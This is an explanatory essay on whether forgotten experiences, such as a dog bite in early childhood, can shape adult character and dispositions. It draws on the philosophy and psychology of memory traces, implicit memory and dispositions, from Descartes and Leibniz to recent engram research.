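# How forgotten experience can shape character and dispositions

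## What the question asks and the kinds of memory it involves

Philosophers have asked since at least the seventeenth century whether an experience can go on shaping a person who has forgotten it, and psychologists have studied the question systematically since the late nineteenth. For example, a woman of forty might be afraid of dogs. She crosses the road to avoid them, and her pulse jumps when one barks behind a fence. A neighbour's dog bit her hand when she was two, but she does not remember it, and nothing she has tried has brought the memory back. If the bite caused her fear, then an event has changed her lastingly, and she cannot find the reason by searching her memory.

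Descartes described almost the same case in *Passions of the soul* in 1649. Some people cannot bear the smell of roses or the presence of a cat. Descartes thought it plausible that a person with an aversion to cats had been terrified by one in infancy without anyone noticing, and that the aversion stayed imprinted on the brain for life although no memory of the fright remained. Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, a survey of the field and its history, identifies this passage as apparently the first clear reference to the phenomenon. But Descartes was guessing. He inferred a fright that nobody saw from an adult's dislike of cats, and in the same article he offered a rival explanation, that a cat had upset the mother during pregnancy and the unborn child had shared her feeling. The adult's dislike fits both explanations equally well, and the same problem arises whenever someone tries to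 infer a forgotten cause from a present reaction.

### The kinds of memory

The verb "remember" covers several capacities, and the woman in the example lacks only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) describes the standard taxonomy, which the psychologist Larry Squire developed in detail. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event as something one experienced, such as a friend knocking over the wine at last week's dinner. Semantic memory is memory for facts, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. Procedural memory is memory for how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, and a person can have it without being able to explain what the skill involves.

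Semantic memory can also concern one's own past. A man may remember that he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents later told him so. He knows that it happened, much as he knows his date of birth, but he does not recall being there. If the woman's mother told her about the bite, she is in the same position. The bite is then part of her autobiographical memory, which includes both the events a person can recall from their own life and the facts they can recall about themselves, but it is not part of her episodic memory. So "she does not remember the bite" can be true in one sense and false in another. The interesting cases are those in which the episodic memory is missing, whatever the person may have learned since from others.

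Episodic memories can also turn into semantic ones. *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy*, a 2026 paper, describes how general knowledge often derives from memories of events that gradually lose their ties to a time and place. A child bitten by a dog might, years later, have forgotten the bite and kept only the belief that dogs bite. Her fear would then rest on a belief she could state, unlike a racing pulse with no belief behind it.

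Implicit memory is an effect of past experience on present performance that does not depend on recalling the experience. For example, someone who reads an unusual word in the morning paper may solve a crossword clue with it more quickly that evening, without thinking of the paper. The idea is much older than the term. Leibniz wrote in 1704 of "remaining effects of former impressions without remembering them", as Schacter reports. A century later, the French philosopher Maine de Biran distinguished a memory that repeats movements, a memory that brings back feelings attached to no clear idea, and a memory that brings back ideas. His memory for feelings comes closest to the fear of dogs. Hermann Ebbinghaus, whose work on lists of nonsense syllables founded the experimental study of memory, also described a large group of experiences that stay hidden from consciousness and yet have a significant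 effect (Roediger, 1990).

Schacter cautions that the modern term "implicit memory" describes what a person experiences, or fails to experience, when the past affects them, and does not by itself imply a separate memory system in the brain. Nor does it imply that the person has forgotten anything. A postman whom a dog bit last month may flinch before he has had time to think, which is an implicit effect of memory, even though he can also describe the bite in detail. The woman's case is narrower than implicit memory in general because she could not recall the event even if she tried.

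Many researchers have since argued more firmly that memory consists of separate systems. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) holds that different brain systems support different kinds of memory. It contrasts declarative memory, which is both episodic and semantic, with a collection of habits, skills, priming (the effect in the crossword example) and simple conditioning. *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory*, a 2023 overview, stresses that the phenomena in this collection have different neural substrates and do not form a single coherent system, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. If a patient keeps a motor skill without remembering the practice sessions, that gives some support to the view that a fear could last in the same way, but the claim about fear needs its own evidence.

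Of these kinds of memory, conditioning fits the dog case most obviously. In conditioning, something that used to leave a person indifferent comes to provoke a response because it occurred, once or repeatedly, together with something that already provoked that response. Descartes gives an everyday example of this too, in which a sick man who chokes down a disgusting medicine afterwards feels the same disgust at anything that tastes like it. In the woman's case, the sight of a dog occurred together with pain and fright, and now the sight alone frightens her. Nothing in this description refers to recollection. But Descartes's patient presumably remembers his medicine very well, and his disgust looks no different as a result.

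### What it means to have no retrievable record

An experience may leave no retrievable record for different reasons, and psychologists began to develop terms for these in the 1960s. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had people learn lists of 12, 24 or 48 words in a single trial, with one, two or four words from each of several named categories. Immediately afterwards, some people had to recall the words unaided, while others were given the category names as cues. Those with cues recalled more, and their advantage grew with the length of the list and shrank as the number of words per category rose. Since the cues did not contain the missing words, Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many words people had failed to recall were still stored in sufficiently intact form, and they described this information as available but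 not accessible.

A dormant record is one that the subject cannot retrieve now but could with the right cue. If the woman's record of the bite is dormant, she might one day smell the creosote on the old neighbour's fence and recall the dog coming round the side of the house. Recent animal studies suggest that records can lie dormant for much longer than the few minutes of a word-list experiment. *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila* (2026) reports that fruit flies' unpleasant association with an odour had stopped showing in their behaviour, but repeated exposure to the same odour brought it back. The study also cites a rodent experiment in which reminders restored a forgotten memory of objects and increased activity in the brain cells involved in the original learning.

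Augustine thought that recognizing something shows it is a memory. *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* discusses a passage in which he observes that when somebody supplies a forgotten item, we accept it as right and do not take it for something new, which would be impossible if the mind had lost it altogether. Recognition is a reasonable test for a forgotten name but a poor one for a bite at the age of two, because people also remember what they have imagined or heard from others, and they tell these sources apart by imperfect signs such as how detailed the memory is. A scene that came back to the woman at the gate could come from her mother's account of the bite. It would be much stronger evidence that she remembered the bite itself if it contained a detail that nobody had ever told her and that someone else could confirm.

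An inaccessible record also survives in the subject, but only someone outside can read or reactivate it. The clearest examples come from rodents. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, describes animals that had learned to fear a place but behaved on ordinary tests as if they had not. When researchers used light to switch on the cells in part of the hippocampus that had been active during the learning, the animals froze in fear. The woman's record would be inaccessible if no smell, place or story could ever bring back the bite, but an observer with a suitable instrument could find the cells that had changed and reactivate them. The category depends on what people are able to do, and what falls into it can change. The same review reports that strengthening the connections of such cells can make the memory retrievable by natural means.

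These animal results apply to the woman's case only with care. The rodents and flies had stopped showing the learned response until experimenters restored it, whereas she has kept the response all along but lacks the recollection. The experiments therefore support the claim that a record can survive without showing in ordinary behaviour. They do not show that a fear can persist without recollection, because we cannot tell from an animal's freezing whether it recalls anything.

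A record is lost when nothing in the subject identifies the episode any more, though a disposition it caused remains. The woman's brain would only be set to react to dogs with alarm. Exactly the same setting could have resulted from a bite on another day, from a different dog that only knocked her down, or from a parent who screamed whenever a dog came near. Even an observer who knew everything about her present state could therefore not tell which history was hers. Descartes seems to have had something like this in mind, since he supposed that an idea of the aversion remained in the brain, with no memory of the event that caused it.

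An external record is evidence of the experience kept outside the subject, such as a hospital note about the stitches or a photograph of a toddler with a bandaged hand. It may or may not exist, whether the subject's own record is dormant, inaccessible or lost. In Descartes's example nobody noticed the cat, so if the memory is gone, no one will ever know about the fright, even though it may have been the cause. Research can hardly do without an external record, because it establishes that the event took place. But it can also make the cause of a fear harder to identify. If a family tells a six-year-old what the dog did to her, hearing the story is a new experience that can itself frighten her, and her adult fear may come more from the story than from the bite.

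Failure to recall does not show which of these conditions holds. *Engram neurons*, a 2023 review, defines forgetting by behaviour and leaves open whether the memory is no longer available, because the changed cells or connections have degraded, or is currently inaccessible. Researchers still dispute which explanation covers most ordinary forgetting. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024) describes loss of the trace as the standard view and argues for a new one that gives more weight to failures of retrieval. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (2025) interprets its results in people as evidence for degradation in storage. A single successful cue would show that the woman's record had been dormant, but no number of failed cues could show that it was lost, because the next one might work.

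### Possibility, occurrence and reach

These distinctions divide the original question into three: whether experience can shape a person who has no retrievable record of it, whether it does, and how much.

The easiest claim to grant, at least in a weak form, is that forgotten experience can shape character. An effect can outlast every sign of what produced it, as a stone step stays hollow long after anyone could say whose feet wore it down. Before moving to narrower senses of "memory", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a very broad one, in which any change that experience makes in an agent's behavioural tendencies may count as memory, whether or not the agent can recall the experience.

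Showing that a forgotten experience actually shaped someone's dispositions takes more evidence than a striking anecdote. Somebody has to establish that the dog bit her, that she cannot recall it even with good cues, and that she would be less afraid today if it had never happened. The third is the hardest to establish, because many people who have never been bitten by a dog are afraid of dogs, and she might have been one of them. Her own history cannot settle this, because it doesn't show how she would have felt without the bite. Settling it requires comparisons between groups of people, or experiments in which the researcher supplies the experience and so knows exactly what it was.

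The woman's fear might be limited to large brown dogs, extend to all dogs, or affect how she deals with anything unpredictable, including strangers. Only near the broad end of that range would it be natural to speak of a character trait, a lasting disposition of feeling, motive and conduct that shows across many kinds of situation. Much of the laboratory work deals with effects near the narrow end. Schacter gives as typical tasks completing a fragment of a word, choosing a preferred item from several, and reading mirror-inverted script. A reliable effect on completing word fragments is very different from a timid or distrustful character, and a single yes to the original question would not distinguish them.

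People who agree that forgotten experience can shape character may still disagree about what survives. For example, both may accept that the bite made the woman afraid, while one believes that her brain still holds a record of the afternoon and the other believes that only the fear is left. If a record survives, some cue or intervention might bring the event back; otherwise, she could learn of it only from an external record. They can't tell who is right from her behaviour around dogs. Schacter summarises two cases from the French psychiatrist Pierre Janet that illustrate the difficulty. A man had appeared in one woman's doorway and told her, wrongly, that her husband was dead. She later had no conscious memory of this, yet she froze with terror whenever she passed the door. Another woman had forgotten the events around her mother's death but had hallucinations that preserved their contents.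 The first woman's terror could reflect either a surviving record or only a disposition, but the second woman's hallucinations are harder to explain unless the details had survived somewhere. Both are single clinical reports from around 1900, so they are more useful for showing what kind of evidence could distinguish the two views than for deciding between them.

A person may also be affected by recalling an experience without recognising it as a memory. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher imagined a painter who paints a scene that he thinks he invented but that exactly matches one he saw as a child. Many people intuitively think he is remembering without believing that he is. Similarly, the woman might have a fleeting image of teeth and a wet muzzle each time a dog approaches, and attribute it to a lively imagination. If that image is what frightens her, she is remembering without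 noticing, and her case doesn't support the claim that experience can shape people without any recall. An investigator who asks only "Do you remember being bitten?" will miss the difference between unnoticed recall and no recall.

The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Some theorists, including Bertrand Russell and more recently the psychologist Stanley Klein, hold that only episodic memory counts as memory. On their usage, the woman has no memory of the bite, only a fear that resulted from it, while on the broad usage her fear is itself a kind of memory. No experiment could decide between these usages. There is a similar choice about "character", which one person may take to mean any settled way of reacting and another only the traits for which we admire or blame people. The choice still matters, because someone who says that her past is present in her as memory is usually claiming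 something about who she is, while someone who says that she has a phobia of dogs is not.

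## What remains when an experience can no longer be recalled

A woman who fears dogs because of a bite she has forgotten differs from the woman she would have been without it. People who agree on this may still disagree about whether the difference is detailed enough for anyone to work out what happened. Leibniz thought it always is, at least for a sufficiently powerful mind. Others think the bite might have left her with a fear but no record of what caused it, and a few have doubted that the past needs to leave anything behind to affect us.

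### Leibniz's superior mind

The claim comes from the Preface to Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to John Locke that Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2005. Leibniz starts with perceptions that nobody notices. Someone who lives beside a mill soon stops attending to its noise, although it still reaches his ears. Someone on the shore hears the roar of the sea but could not pick out the sound of a single wave. Leibniz reasoned that each wave must affect the hearer a little, because a hundred thousand nothings could not add up to a roar. He thought these tiny perceptions also guide our conduct, even when we turn left rather than right for no reason we can name.

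He then applied the idea to the past. A person's present perceptions preserve traces of his earlier states, and a superior mind could know those states from the traces even when the person has no conscious memory of them. Leibniz added that people might gradually improve until they could recover such memories at need. On his view, then, the woman has an inaccessible record of the bite, which might one day become a merely dormant one. (He also thought that the traces make someone the same individual over time, a role that Locke gave to consciousness.)

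One reason to expect the traces to last is Leibniz's view that nature never makes leaps. Jorgensen (2009), in *The Principle of Continuity and Leibniz's Theory of Consciousness*, explains this as the requirement that a thing changing from one state to another pass through all the states in between. Leibniz even treated rest as infinitely slow motion, so that one law could cover moving and resting bodies. Jorgensen argues, against the standard interpretation at the time, that consciousness for Leibniz is also a matter of degree and depends on how distinct a perception is. If so, a memory that drops out of consciousness has become less distinct, and we have no reason to think it has vanished.

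But gradual change doesn't guarantee that a record survives. If someone slowly mixes a litre of water at 20 degrees with a litre at 40, the result is two litres at 30, and a thermometer cannot distinguish them from two litres that were at 30 all along. Leibniz could answer that a mind able to follow every particle would still see a difference, because he also held that no two things are perfectly alike and that nature is infinitely detailed. So his conclusion depends on infinite detail as well as on continuity, and he had no way of checking that a brain contains such detail. Even if the world as a whole preserves every difference, the differences may not stay inside the woman, whose body has been giving off heat and exchanging matter with its surroundings for nearly forty years.

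### What remembering requires

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher asked a narrower question in their 1966 paper "Remembering", which became the standard philosophical account of memory. They wanted to know what has to be true for someone to be remembering a past event. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote their three conditions, which for a public event such as a dog bite come to this:

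1. The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. The person observed the event.
3. The experience of the event helped to produce a state, or a succession of states, in the person, and this finally helped to produce the present representation.

In *Beyond the causal theory*, Michaelian and Robins use an example to show why the causal condition is needed. Roger goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident, which also leaves him prone to making up stories. One of these stories happens to match the show in every detail. Although Roger was at the show and represents it correctly, he isn't remembering it, because his experience of the show played no part in producing the story.

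Remembering an event requires more than a causal link to it. Suppose that before the accident Roger told his friend Lane about the show, and that Lane now tells him about it. The show is a cause of what Roger now believes, but he has relearned it from Lane. The woman with the dog phobia is in the same position if she knows about the bite from her mother. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the causal chain to run through a memory trace, which they described as a structural analogue of the event. Sutton and Windhorst explain this to mean that the trace has at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. If the woman could recall that the dog was brown and came through a gap in the fence, one feature of the trace would have to correspond to the colour and another to the gap.

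She can recall neither, so the requirement does not apply. The theory is about what remembering requires, and it does not imply that every experience leaves a trace or that every lasting effect of an experience is a trace. Michaelian and Robins illustrate this with another version of Roger's story. A hypnotist at the show leaves Roger highly suggestible, and while he is in that state, Lane describes the show to him and he believes all of it. The show made him suggestible, and his suggestibility helps explain why he now represents the show as he does, but it contains no information about the show. A fear of dogs could likewise be an effect of the bite that contains no information about it.

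Descartes described a similar leftover in a letter of 1630. One man wants to dance when he hears a galliard, a lively court dance, while another wants to cry because something bad has happened to him every time he has heard one. An earlier entry on memory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explanation works whether the man who cries can describe the sad occasions in detail or has no idea why he is in tears. It requires only a link between the music and the sadness, so he need not remember the dates, the places or the misfortunes.

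The exact location of a trace doesn't matter on this theory either. Martin and Deutscher imagined a student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during the examination. The marks are part of his body, but he does not remember the textbook. They also imagined creatures who receive a metal box at birth. These creatures can remember nothing when separated from the box, but while connected to it they remember just as we do. They don't consult the box, just as we don't consult our brains. If the woman has a scar on her hand, it is like the marks on the student's palm. She could read it as evidence of a bite, as a doctor could, but she would be inferring the bite rather than remembering it.

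One of Martin and Deutscher's refinements also applies to dispositions. They counted an experience as operative in producing a result even if something else would have produced the same result without it. Suppose the bite made the woman afraid, but her mother's warnings would have made her just as afraid a year later. The bite is still what made her afraid. An investigator who compared her with an unbitten sister who heard the same warnings would find two equally frightened women and might wrongly conclude that the bite had played no part in her fear.

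### Could the past act without a trace?

Some philosophers objected to including traces in a theory of remembering at all. Eddy Zemach complained, in a passage quoted by Michaelian and Robins, that this lets philosophy "dictate to science what to discover in the human brain". Norman Malcolm had the opposite worry, that it inserts a scientific notion into an everyday concept. Martin and Deutscher can meet both objections with the fairly modest claim that some continuous state links the experience to the recollection, leaving its physical nature to others. Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein had raised a deeper doubt about whether any such state need exist.

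In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell discussed responses that depend on past experience, which he called "mnemic phenomena". A burnt child fears the fire, even if the burn left no visible mark. The smell of peat smoke reminds a man of an earlier occasion only if he has smelled it before. We observe the past event, the present stimulus and the response, but Russell pointed out that the brain change supposed to connect them was a hypothesis. He suggested that we could state the laws of these responses without it, in the form "A, B, C in the past, together with X now, cause Y now". Part of the cause would then be an event that no longer exists. Russell saw no objection in principle to this, because he thought of causal laws as observed regularities and did not think a cause had to act directly on its effect.

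On this account, a disposition is not something that exists in a person between its manifestations. The sleeping woman has no fear of dogs stored in her. It is only true that, given what happened when she was two, seeing a dog will frighten her.

Russell knew that brain injuries can destroy memory, but he did not think this settled the matter. Such injuries show that an intact brain is necessary for remembering, but not that a brain in the right state would be sufficient without the past event. To show that, he wrote, we would have to be able to see a difference between the brain of a man who had seen New York and the brain of one who had not. He did not believe in mnemic causation, in which the past acts directly, because plants also show effects of their past and he was reluctant to introduce a special kind of causation throughout living nature. His working hypothesis was that experience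 affects behaviour by changing the body, though he kept mnemic causation as a possibility that no one had excluded.

Wittgenstein even questioned whether remembering requires a trace. Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* quotes remarks that Wittgenstein dictated in 1947 and that were published after his death in *Zettel*. In one, he recognises a man he saw years ago, remembers his name, and asks, "Why must a trace have been left behind?" If the idea of a psychological regularity with no physiological regularity behind it upsets our concepts of causality, he thinks it is high time that something upset them. He compares the case to plants whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant as the parent, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant, so the only way to know what will grow is to find out where the seed came from. He also asks why a natural law should not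 connect the first and last states of a system while leaving out the state in between, and warns the reader not to picture one as exerting an influence on the other.

Biologists can now tell species apart by the DNA in their seeds, but this shows only that actual seeds don't work as Wittgenstein described, not that what he described is impossible. The rodent experiments are more important because they bear on Russell's demand for a sufficient state. Researchers switched on cells that had been active during learning, and a response that had disappeared came back. This is stronger evidence than memory loss after brain damage, because the researchers restored the response by acting on the animal's present state. A defender of mnemic causation could still reply that the animals had been trained, so the training might be part of the cause. Refuting this completely would require two animals in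 exactly the same present state, only one of which had been trained. If they always behaved alike, the past training would not be contributing anything further to present behavior.

No one can carry out that comparison on a whole brain, but the direct-action view has a problem even without it. It does not explain why events between an experience and its later effects should matter. A blow to the head, a drug or a later lesson can alter what a past experience does to us, and we can see how if the experience works through a state that persists in the brain. Deutscher later made a related point against philosophers who define remembering as keeping knowledge one has had before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that nobody can plausibly explain what keeping knowledge consists in without a causal connection. These are good reasons to believe in some lasting physical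 change, but much weaker reasons to believe in a separate record of each event. Part of Wittgenstein's doubt remains if nothing in the brain corresponds to the bite alone.

### Many experiences in the same connections

Martin and Deutscher compared a trace with the groove of a gramophone record, which suggests that each experience has its own place. Many philosophers and psychologists now think of traces as distributed, meaning that the brain stores experiences in the strengths of the connections between its cells. Each experience strengthens some connections and weakens others, and the next experience alters many of the same ones, so that no part of the store belongs exclusively to a single experience. Remembering happens when a cue sets off a pattern of activity that these connections shape.

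Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that this account is incompatible with the causal theory. Under that theory, telling remembering from relearning requires tracing a present representation back to one particular experience, and distributed traces provide no way to follow an individual memory's history. If a hundred encounters with dogs have altered the same connections, and the woman now pictures a dog coming at her through a fence, nothing identifies the bite as the source of that image.

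One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from work by Gerard O'Brien, is that the store may blend experiences while each act of remembering still produces a distinct pattern of activity, which can represent one event. This explains how a person with such a brain could think about a single event, but it does not answer Robins's question about history, because the same pattern might arise from a combination of several other experiences. The philosopher Sven Bernecker proposes instead that traces are distributed only in their physical realisation, so each can still carry content from an experience to its recall. The content may change or lose detail, as long as nothing new is added. If true, this would be enough for the causal theory, but it depends on the content remaining separable after blending, which is the point in dispute.

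Sutton and Windhorst would drop the requirement that each experience have its own trace. They compare remembering to making a collage, and describe a witness who sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone tells him that the car was green, and from then on he remembers it as green. His memory has become more accurate by taking in information that did not come from the crash. If ordinary memories mix traces from many sources, then the trace of a forgotten experience, such as the bite in the woman's case, may also be mixed with others. Whether anyone could separate it out depends on how the mixing works.

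### A worked example with three encounters

Suppose that an animal meets dogs three times, that each encounter is either good (1) or bad (0), and that the animal stores only the number of encounters and their average, which determines how willingly it will approach the next dog. If the encounters are 1, 0, 1, the average goes from 1 to 1/2 to 2/3. If another animal's encounters are 0, 1, 1, its average goes from 0 to 1/2 to 2/3. The two animals are therefore indistinguishable from the second encounter on. Someone who knew everything the animals had stored could work out that each had met two good dogs and one bad one, but not when the bad one came. The bad encounter still makes each animal warier than it would have been after three good ones.

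Now suppose that the animal starts with a value V of 0 and changes it after each encounter by the rule

V ← V + 0.5(r − V),

where r is 1 for a good encounter and 0 for a bad one. In words, V moves halfway from where it was to the latest result. For the sequence 1, 0, 1 it goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. For 0, 1, 1 it stays at 0, then goes to 0.5 and 0.75. The order now makes a difference, because the latest encounter contributes a half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth.

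An outsider who knows the rule and the number of encounters can recover the whole sequence by working backward from V. He doubles V. If the result is 1 or more, the latest encounter was good and he subtracts 1; otherwise it was bad. He then repeats this with what is left. Starting from 0.625, he gets 1.25 (good, leaving 0.25), then 0.5 (bad), then 1 (good), which gives 1, 0, 1. The animal cannot do this, and it approaches dogs somewhat readily without access to the reason. Its record of the encounters is a single number that looks like only a degree of confidence.

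The outsider needs to know the number of encounters because two good encounters give 0.75, and so does the sequence 0, 1, 1. The bad encounter in that sequence came when V was already 0 and did not change it, so he can detect it only from the count. He also needs to know what kinds of encounter were possible. If an encounter could be middling, with r = 0.5, then a bad, a middling and a good one, in that order, would end at 0.625, and he could not tell that history from 1, 0, 1.

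Precision matters too. Suppose that the store can hold V only in steps of a quarter and drops any remainder.

| Encounters, oldest first | Average | V | V in steps of a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
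| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

At full precision, all eight histories have different values. After rounding, they fall into pairs that differ only in the oldest encounter, so the stored value no longer depends on that encounter. A store with more steps would lose old encounters too, but later. Each doubling of the number of steps preserves one more encounter, so a store with 1,024 steps can hold ten. Preserving a bite through a hundred later encounters would take more than 10³⁰ steps. Leibniz's superior mind could read the bite from V only if nature were as fine as he believed.

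Averaging and rounding both reduce the eight histories to four values. Averaging loses the date of a bad encounter but keeps its effect, however long ago it happened. Rounding removes the oldest encounter and its effect, so an animal with a bad start behaves exactly like one with a good start. If the woman's record in the dog case is lost, only averaging lets her past still make a difference even though nothing identifies it. An early experience can also keep its effect under the halving rule if it prevents later ones. An animal that avoids dogs after one bad encounter has no good encounters to raise V again.

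Real brains have an enormous number of connections and can therefore preserve more, but even a larger store can lose events. Suppose that a child's encounters with dogs vary in three ways: the dog is large or small, the place is a garden or a street, and the time is morning or evening. Her brain counts how often each pair of features has occurred together, such as "large" with "garden" or "street" with "evening". One child meets a large dog in a garden in the morning, a large dog in a street in the evening, a small dog in a garden in the evening and a small dog in a street in the morning. Another child meets the other four combinations. The two children have had no kind of encounter in common, yet every pair of features has occurred exactly once for both, so all twelve counts are the same. Each encounter changed three of the counts, but nobody could use the final counts to tell the two childhoods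 apart.

A distributed store contains a record of an event, in the sense that matters here, if different histories would have left it in different states and someone with the right knowledge could tell from its state that the event was part of its history. An event can alter the store without leaving such a record.

### Testing for a surviving record

Since nobody can yet decode a person's history of dog encounters from her brain, researchers rely on less direct tests. The most familiar is to supply a cue, which is informative only if the person produces more than the cue contained. Martin and Deutscher used the same criterion to distinguish the student with the burnt palm, who can produce only what he inscribed there. Deutscher later described a variant of the relearning case in which a friend's account does start to bring the past back, and the listener feels close to remembering much more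 than he has heard. That feeling proves little by itself because, as Sutton and Windhorst point out, merely believing that the event happened can also call up vivid details. In a good cueing test, researchers therefore give the same cues to people who never had the experience and measure how many correct details they produce by guessing.

Getting a detail right more often than guessing would is good evidence that a trace survives, but the philosopher Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory would complicate this inference. On this theory, remembering is a reliable kind of imagining, which often draws on traces of the event but does not have to. If he is right, the woman could in principle remember the bite correctly by drawing on other stored information, so her success would not show that a trace of the bite itself had survived. We would still need to explain why she got right a detail that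 others with similar general knowledge got wrong.

Ebbinghaus devised a memory test that does not require recall. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then measured how much less work it took to learn them again. The reduction is called savings. If a list took 20 readings the first time and takes 12 the second, the savings are 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent. A learner who could not recall a single syllable before relearning the list might still show savings, which would mean that something from the first learning had remained.

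Some of that 40 per cent may come from general practice, since people get better at learning lists. To control for this, the same person can learn a new list of the same kind at the same time. If the new list takes 16 readings and the old one 12, only the 4 readings saved can be due to having learned the old list before. A similar test for fear would compare people who had lost a fear with comparable people who never had it, to see whether one mild fright brings back the old fear faster than it produces a new one. Savings would show that the earlier fear had left a difference, but not that the difference included any information about how the fear began. An animal with a V of 0.25 needs only one good encounter to get above 0.6, while an animal at 0 needs two, whether or not anyone could decode their histories. Relearning also alters the store, so a researcher who finds savings cannot then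 test the unaltered trace.

The third way to look for a record is to activate part of the brain directly. Stimulation might frighten even an animal that had never learned anything, so a convincing experiment has to show that activating the cells involved in one episode produces the response appropriate to that episode, and that activating a similar number of other cells does not. This result would show that the cells are part of a surviving basis for the response, but not how much detail they preserve, since a cell may help produce fear after many different experiences.

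Failures are harder to interpret in all three cases. The cue may have been the wrong one, the relearning task may have drawn on something else, or the electrode or light may have missed the relevant cells. Still, a failure is some evidence that no record survives. Suppose there is an even chance that a record survives, and that a cue reveals a surviving record 60 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. After one failure, the chance that a record survives drops to about 29 per cent, and after a second, independent failure, to about 14 per cent. But two failures with the same photograph are not independent, and for a bite at the age of two, nobody knows how often a cue would reveal a surviving record. Researchers could estimate that rate only from people whose early records they had already shown to survive by some other means.

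Repeated failure to recover a record can therefore make it probable that the record is lost. To prove the loss, we would have to know the rule that updates the state and show that two different histories end in exactly the same state, as we could for the running average. No one knows the rules of the human brain well enough to do that for a single childhood event.

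## Dispositions, character traits and what it takes for experience to form them

The woman is afraid of dogs whether or not her brain still holds a record of the bite. She is afraid of them even while she sits at her desk with no dog in sight, because being afraid of dogs is a matter of how she would react if one came near. Philosophers call such a property a disposition and define it by a trigger, here the approach of a dog, and a response, here alarm.

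### Triggers, responses and interference

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass, which would shatter if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest general definition, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed. A thing is disposed to give response M in circumstances C if and only if it would give M if C occurred. Everyday words such as "fragile" leave both M and C unstated, so it is unclear whether a house of cards, which collapses rather than shatters, counts as fragile. "Timid" is even vaguer, so anyone testing the claim that an experience made someone timid must first specify what she would do and in what circumstances.

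The simple definition also fails when something interferes. A glass in thick packing material is still fragile, although it would survive a blow. Similarly, a sedative might keep the woman calm beside a dog without curing her fear. Interference can also produce the response without the disposition. David Lewis imagined someone who hates styrofoam so much that he tears up any styrofoam dish he hears somebody strike. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A man who crosses the road to avoid dogs because his wife is allergic to them may likewise look as frightened as the woman does. C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is dead, but it would carry current if touched.

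Lewis repaired the definition by adding an intrinsic property, meaning one that a thing has in itself, whatever its surroundings. On his version, a thing is disposed to give M in C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause M. This handles Martin's wire, which has no such property until the device acts. The packing and the styrofoam are more difficult, and philosophers still disagree about whether to build such interference into the description of the trigger. But Lewis's definition refers only to a property that the thing has now, and it doesn't matter how the thing acquired it. (B is also just the sort of lasting state that Russell thought the laws of behaviour could in principle do without.)

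### From reflexes to character traits

Many things besides character traits fit this definition, at least roughly:

| Kind | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | A puff of air in the eye | Blinking |
| Habit | Walking into a dark kitchen | Reaching for the light switch where it used to be |
| Skill | A request for a tune, with a lyre to hand | Playing it |
| Mood | Any small annoyance on the day after a sleepless night | Snapping at people |
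| Preference | An offer of tea or coffee | Choosing tea |
| Character trait | A mistake in one's favour on a bill, a friend's lie, a chance to cheat | Pointing out the mistake, indignation, refusing |

Blinking is a reflex that nobody has to learn. Habits and skills both come from practice, but a habit can continue after it has stopped being useful, whereas a musician can choose what to play and whether to play at all. A mood changes many responses at once and then passes. A preference for tea may last a lifetime but affect only what the person drinks.

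Honesty lasts too, but it affects what a person feels and notices as well as what she does. In *Emotions, Memories, and Narratives*, Campeggiani and Teroni (2024) point out that a pathological liar may be just as quick as an honest person to notice when a situation calls for the truth. Unlike the liar, the honest person cares about the truth, so she is glad when people respect it and ashamed when she is tempted to distort it. They therefore treat character traits as lasting dispositions to feel emotions, organised around something the person values. On this account, even if the woman's fear had spread well beyond dogs, it would belong to a character trait only if it came from something she cared about, such as safety.

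Some philosophers doubt that traits resemble fragility closely enough for the comparison to help. Webber (2013), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, argues that many traits are not tendencies to react to a stimulus with a piece of behaviour, and that the psychology of attitudes describes them better. Alvarez (2017), in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, argues that although a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a person who has never shown courage in any way is not brave, even if she would have acted bravely in the right circumstances. If Alvarez is right, having a trait requires having shown it at some point, but not remembering having done so. A man who once pulled a child out of a river would not become less brave by forgetting it.

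### Aristotle on habit

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle traced character to repeated action. He observed that nobody can train a stone to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, but people become builders by building, lyre players by playing the lyre, and brave by doing brave things. Practice also produces bad builders, and a man who runs away from everything becomes a coward. One who gets used to standing his ground becomes brave and then finds it easier to stand his ground. Aristotle therefore thought that the habits we form from our earliest youth make "all the difference".

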